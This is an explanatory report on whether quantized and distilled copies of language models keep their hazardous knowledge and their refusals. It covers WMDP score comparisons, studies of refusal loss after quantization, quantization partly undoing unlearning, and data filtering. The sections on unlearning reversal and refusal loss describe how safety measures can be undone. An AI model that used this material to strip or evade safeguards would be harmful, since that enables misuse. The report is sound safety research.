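At 4 bits, a quantized copy probably keeps nearly all of the original's hazardous knowledge. This is mostly inferred from general knowledge tests, because published hazardous-knowledge scores for the same model before and after quantization are hard to find. A distilled copy learns such knowledge from its teacher only if the teacher's outputs contain it, but the model it was trained from may already have plenty. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether a copy still refuses harmful requests, which is separate from whether it has the knowledge.

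### What WMDP measures

Evaluators use "hazardous knowledge" to mean information that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The best-known public test for it is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the questions cost over $200,000 to develop and that at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

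The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Its questions avoid the most dangerous details and cover knowledge that leads up to them, resembles them or forms one component of an attack. Its developers also removed sensitive and export-controlled material. A model with a low score therefore probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

A high score is much weaker evidence of danger. Li, Pan and colleagues point out that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. Picking the right answer out of four is also easier than producing it, and no written test covers the practical work.

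WMDP is therefore a limited test of quantized copies, which tend to lose more capability on long tasks than on single questions. A copy could keep its WMDP score and still do noticeably worse on a task like the 32-step network attack that government testers gave Kimi K3.

### Scores before and after quantization

Papers on unlearning are a natural place to look for direct comparisons, because many report WMDP scores for an intact model, an unlearned version and a quantized version. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B this way, but it quantizes only the unlearned versions, so it reports no 4-bit scores for the intact models.

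The closest substitute is a model that unlearning barely changed. One of the methods they tested, LUNAR, redirects the model's intermediate values and leaves the parts that hold the facts almost untouched. Quantizing the result to NF4 gave these scores:

| Model and subject | Intact, 16 bits | After LUNAR, 16 bits | After LUNAR, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, biology | 76.3 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
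| Llama, chemistry | 53.3 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 47.7 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen, biology | 80.3 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 56.0 | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 53.7 | 50.1 | 51.4 |

No score fell, which suggests that 4-bit rounding did not destroy much hazardous knowledge. But rounding may also have undone some of the unlearning, and a small recovery of knowledge could have masked a small loss. A different lightly unlearned version of Llama lost 2 points in chemistry when quantized.

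The remaining evidence that hazardous knowledge survives comes from general knowledge tests. WMDP has the same format as MMLU, and rounding a model's weights should not affect dangerous facts more than other facts. If a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B keeps 95% of its margin over guessing, which is typical of a good 4-bit copy, its biology score would fall from 76.3% to roughly 73.7%. At 3 bits and below, the loss could be much larger. The estimate is less certain for closed frontier models, because it also assumes that results from open models apply to them.

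### Does the copy still refuse?

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful questions even though the model still contains the answers. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's other behavior, so rounding those weights can disrupt refusal while leaving the knowledge in place.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that two older chat models, each with 7 billion weights, complied with far more harmful instructions after quantization. Before it, Llama-2 complied with 0.3% of them and Gemma with 9.2%. The team made 4-bit copies using three methods that include some training, and trained them on ordinary, harmless examples. Llama-2's rate rose to 17–42% and Gemma's to 21–39%.

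The 8-bit copies were almost as compliant as the 4-bit ones, at 15% to 42% for Llama and 18% to 37% for Gemma. Rounding steps are about 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so rounding is unlikely to be the main cause. The training that accompanied the rounding probably caused much of the damage.

AWQ, which involves no such training, had a smaller effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it with different sampling settings, under which the unquantized Llama complied 29.8% of the time and the 4-bit AWQ copy complied 42.4% of the time, an increase of about 13 points. The paper also presents a way to retrain quantized models that restores their refusals to nearly the original level.

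*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) evaluates 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety tests. Quantization methods could weaken safety behavior whether or not they involved training, and some of those that did involve training performed worse. No method was consistently the safest.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) reports a more alarming result from tests of quantized copies of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary text stayed level or improved. Seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ were among these nine. The table shows the largest change in either direction for several formats. It uses refusals as judged by another language model, which gives somewhat smaller changes.

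| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 points |

A 4-bit copy could refuse almost exactly as often as the original or hardly at all, depending on how it was made. Very small models had the worst results. The 1B Llama lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, the 3B Llama lost 23 and 21, and the 7B Mistral lost 16 and 12.

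The claim that quality held up is less secure. Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a copy's text resembles reference text. By that measure, both 1B Llama copies improved by more than 8 points, which is hard to believe of models that had lost most of their precision. A proper capability test might have shown that some of these copies were damaged.

Other studies found almost no change at 4 bits. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave 313 forbidden requests to several models and measured the share of answers that a grading model scored as harmful:

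| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Internal measurements of the 4-bit Qwen3 copies were less reassuring, because signals linked to complying had become relatively stronger on harmful requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues treat this as an early warning, but the copies' answers got no worse, so it isn't clear how much the shift matters.

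Ferrara's *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (2026) found that quantized models still refuse harmful requests. The study used models including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which are larger and newer than those in the studies that found big losses.

### Why the refusal studies disagree

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. With quantization, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in one test, and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8% in another. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

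The Llama copy had not become better at recognizing harm. It also seemed to refuse more harmless requests that were worded like the harmful ones.

Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors increased refusals in some versions and decreased them in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse the shift. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the pattern of rounding errors, which differs with every model and quantization method, so two accurate audits can disagree if they tested different files.

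As in the table above, Q4_K_M files showed no significant shift, and neither did 8-bit copies after correction for the number of tests. In one test, the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests changed even in the 8-bit copies, much like the answer flips described earlier. Only a change in the overall rate is therefore good evidence of harm. These results all come from small models, and the pattern may be milder in large ones.

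Refusals matter less to a company worried about theft than these studies might suggest because, as Kaya notes, someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. Accidental loss of refusals matters more to ordinary users, who run a 4-bit copy assuming that the original's safety tests apply to it.

### How unlearned knowledge can return

Unlearning is meant to protect better than refusal by removing knowledge from the model, but many unlearning methods only suppress it, and quantization can partly undo the suppression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues documented this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). According to a summary by Sadhu and colleagues, quantizing unlearned models to 4 bits restored up to 83% of the knowledge.

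The usual explanation is that unlearning changes each weight very slightly. Suppose the quantization levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.240 to 0.241. Both values round to 0.2, so the weight is the same in quantized copies of the original and unlearned models, and that part of the unlearning is lost.

In the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested, the changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit levels. If weights are spread evenly between levels, the chance that a change makes a weight round to a different level is the size of the change divided by the gap, so only about 0.1% to 2% of the weights would have a different stored value.

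Quantization can roughly preserve the average of the small weight changes made by unlearning, so the conclusion that these changes round to zero is too simple. Suppose unlearning raises 1,000 weights by 0.001 each, for a total of 1.0, and quantization then rounds the weights to steps of 0.1. About ten of the weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of those jumps by a full 0.1, which also adds up to 1.0. These fewer, larger changes may or may not still suppress the hazardous knowledge, so quantization could restore anywhere from none of it to a large share.

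That is roughly what happened on WMDP in their tests, published in May 2026. Unlearning lowered the score, and the last column gives the share of that drop that 4-bit quantization reversed.

| Model, subject and unlearning method | Intact | Unlearned, 16 bits | Unlearned, 4 bits | Share regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, biology, gradient ascent | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 10% |
| Llama, biology, NPO | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | none |
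| Qwen, biology, NPO | 80.3 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 7% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity, SimNPO | 53.7 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 50% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity, GU+SimNPO | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 54% |

(Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material. The other methods train it to treat that material as a bad answer, and GU+SimNPO also tries to protect unrelated abilities.)

Most changes were small. The scores seem to be based on about 300 questions, so a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. The two large recoveries in cybersecurity could not easily be chance, and they are larger than the gains of up to 5 or 7 points that the paper mentions in its text.

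The first row is less worrying than it looks, because the extra 5 points may not represent recovered knowledge. Gradient ascent had also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 60.3% to 23.5%, about the same as guessing, so the model had lost far more than its knowledge of biology.

Sadhu and colleagues propose a remedy called MANSU, which changes only the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and makes each change at least as large as the gap between quantization levels. With this method, quantization lowered the WMDP score in every case they tested. But the unlearning was incomplete. The 4-bit Qwen copy still scored 58.1% in biology, keeping 60% of the intact model's margin over guessing.

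Like quantization, a short round of further training can reverse unlearning, so a developer who releases an unlearned open-weight model should assume that the knowledge is recoverable even if the 4-bit copy passes the test. A quantized copy of a stolen original that never went through unlearning needs no such recovery, because the knowledge was never removed.

### What a student takes from its teacher

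A quantized copy inherits any knowledge that remains in the original model's weights but no longer appears in its outputs, whereas a distilled copy does not, because it learns only from those outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, turned this into a safeguard. They first showed that ordinary unlearning is fragile. Even when they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, a few steps of further training brought the unwanted ability back, because the imitation had changed the model's outputs without removing the ability from its weights.

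Lee, Foote and colleagues then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned teacher. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones, because it had no old knowledge to uncover. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also propose a method that needs less, called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. They report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP.

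Most students, however, start as trained models that already have knowledge. The intact Llama and Qwen models that Sadhu and colleagues tested, which anyone can download, scored 76.3% and 80.3% on WMDP's biology questions. A student built on either would start with that knowledge even if its teacher's outputs left the subject out entirely, and training it on math and code would probably not remove much of it.

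The teacher may still make such a student more dangerous indirectly. According to the WMDP paper, a model that scores high on the benchmark may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence. Distillation transfers multi-step reasoning best, so a student could end up with its own base model's facts and its teacher's reasoning. This is an inference, and testing it would take a harder evaluation than WMDP, because the student's WMDP score might barely change.

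Removing hazardous material before pretraining avoids the problem of hidden knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the pretraining data gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. These safeguards should carry over to copies, since quantization can't uncover knowledge a model never had, and a distilled student can't learn it from that model. But Li, Pan and colleagues warn that users may put hazardous knowledge back through fine-tuning, so filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

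### How much hacking ability survives data removal?

Filtering also works less well when the unwanted ability overlaps with a wanted one. Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while trying to keep the model's general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

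On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, about 90% of the unfiltered version's 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 33% for the previous model. The new generation therefore gained 57.5 points without filtering and 48 with it, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

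The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter in a long attack where every step has to work. Still, the result suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from being good at programming, which no filter can remove without ruining the product. The developer of a student model could likewise delete every example about security from the teacher's outputs and still produce a fairly capable attacker. Factual knowledge in biology may be easier to separate from other abilities, though the WMDP results above show that unlearning it often damages general ability too.

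### Do illicit copies lack safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models lack the safeguards of the originals. This is plainly true of the safeguards that companies offering closed models run outside the model, such as monitoring accounts, screening requests and banning users. Those protections are not in the weights or the answers, so a copy made without permission lacks them, whether it is a student model trained on the answers or a quantized version of stolen weights.

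A quantized copy usually keeps most of the original model's refusals, with the exceptions described above. A student may learn some if its training data includes the teacher's refusals, but the accused companies mainly collected answers about reasoning, coding and tool use, which would contain few. The student's refusals then depend on the safety training its own developer adds. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, took steps to limit misuse of K3.1 Pro, so a distilled model isn't necessarily unprotected.

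The claim also suggests that dangerous abilities spread along with useful ones. That is plausible for hacking, because it overlaps with programming, but less plausible for biology and chemistry. If a closed model declines to discuss dangerous subjects, most of the student's hazardous knowledge will come from its own earlier training. Testing a base model's hazardous knowledge before and after training it on a closed model's answers would show how much the teacher added. Neither Anthropic nor the companies it accuses appear to have published such results.
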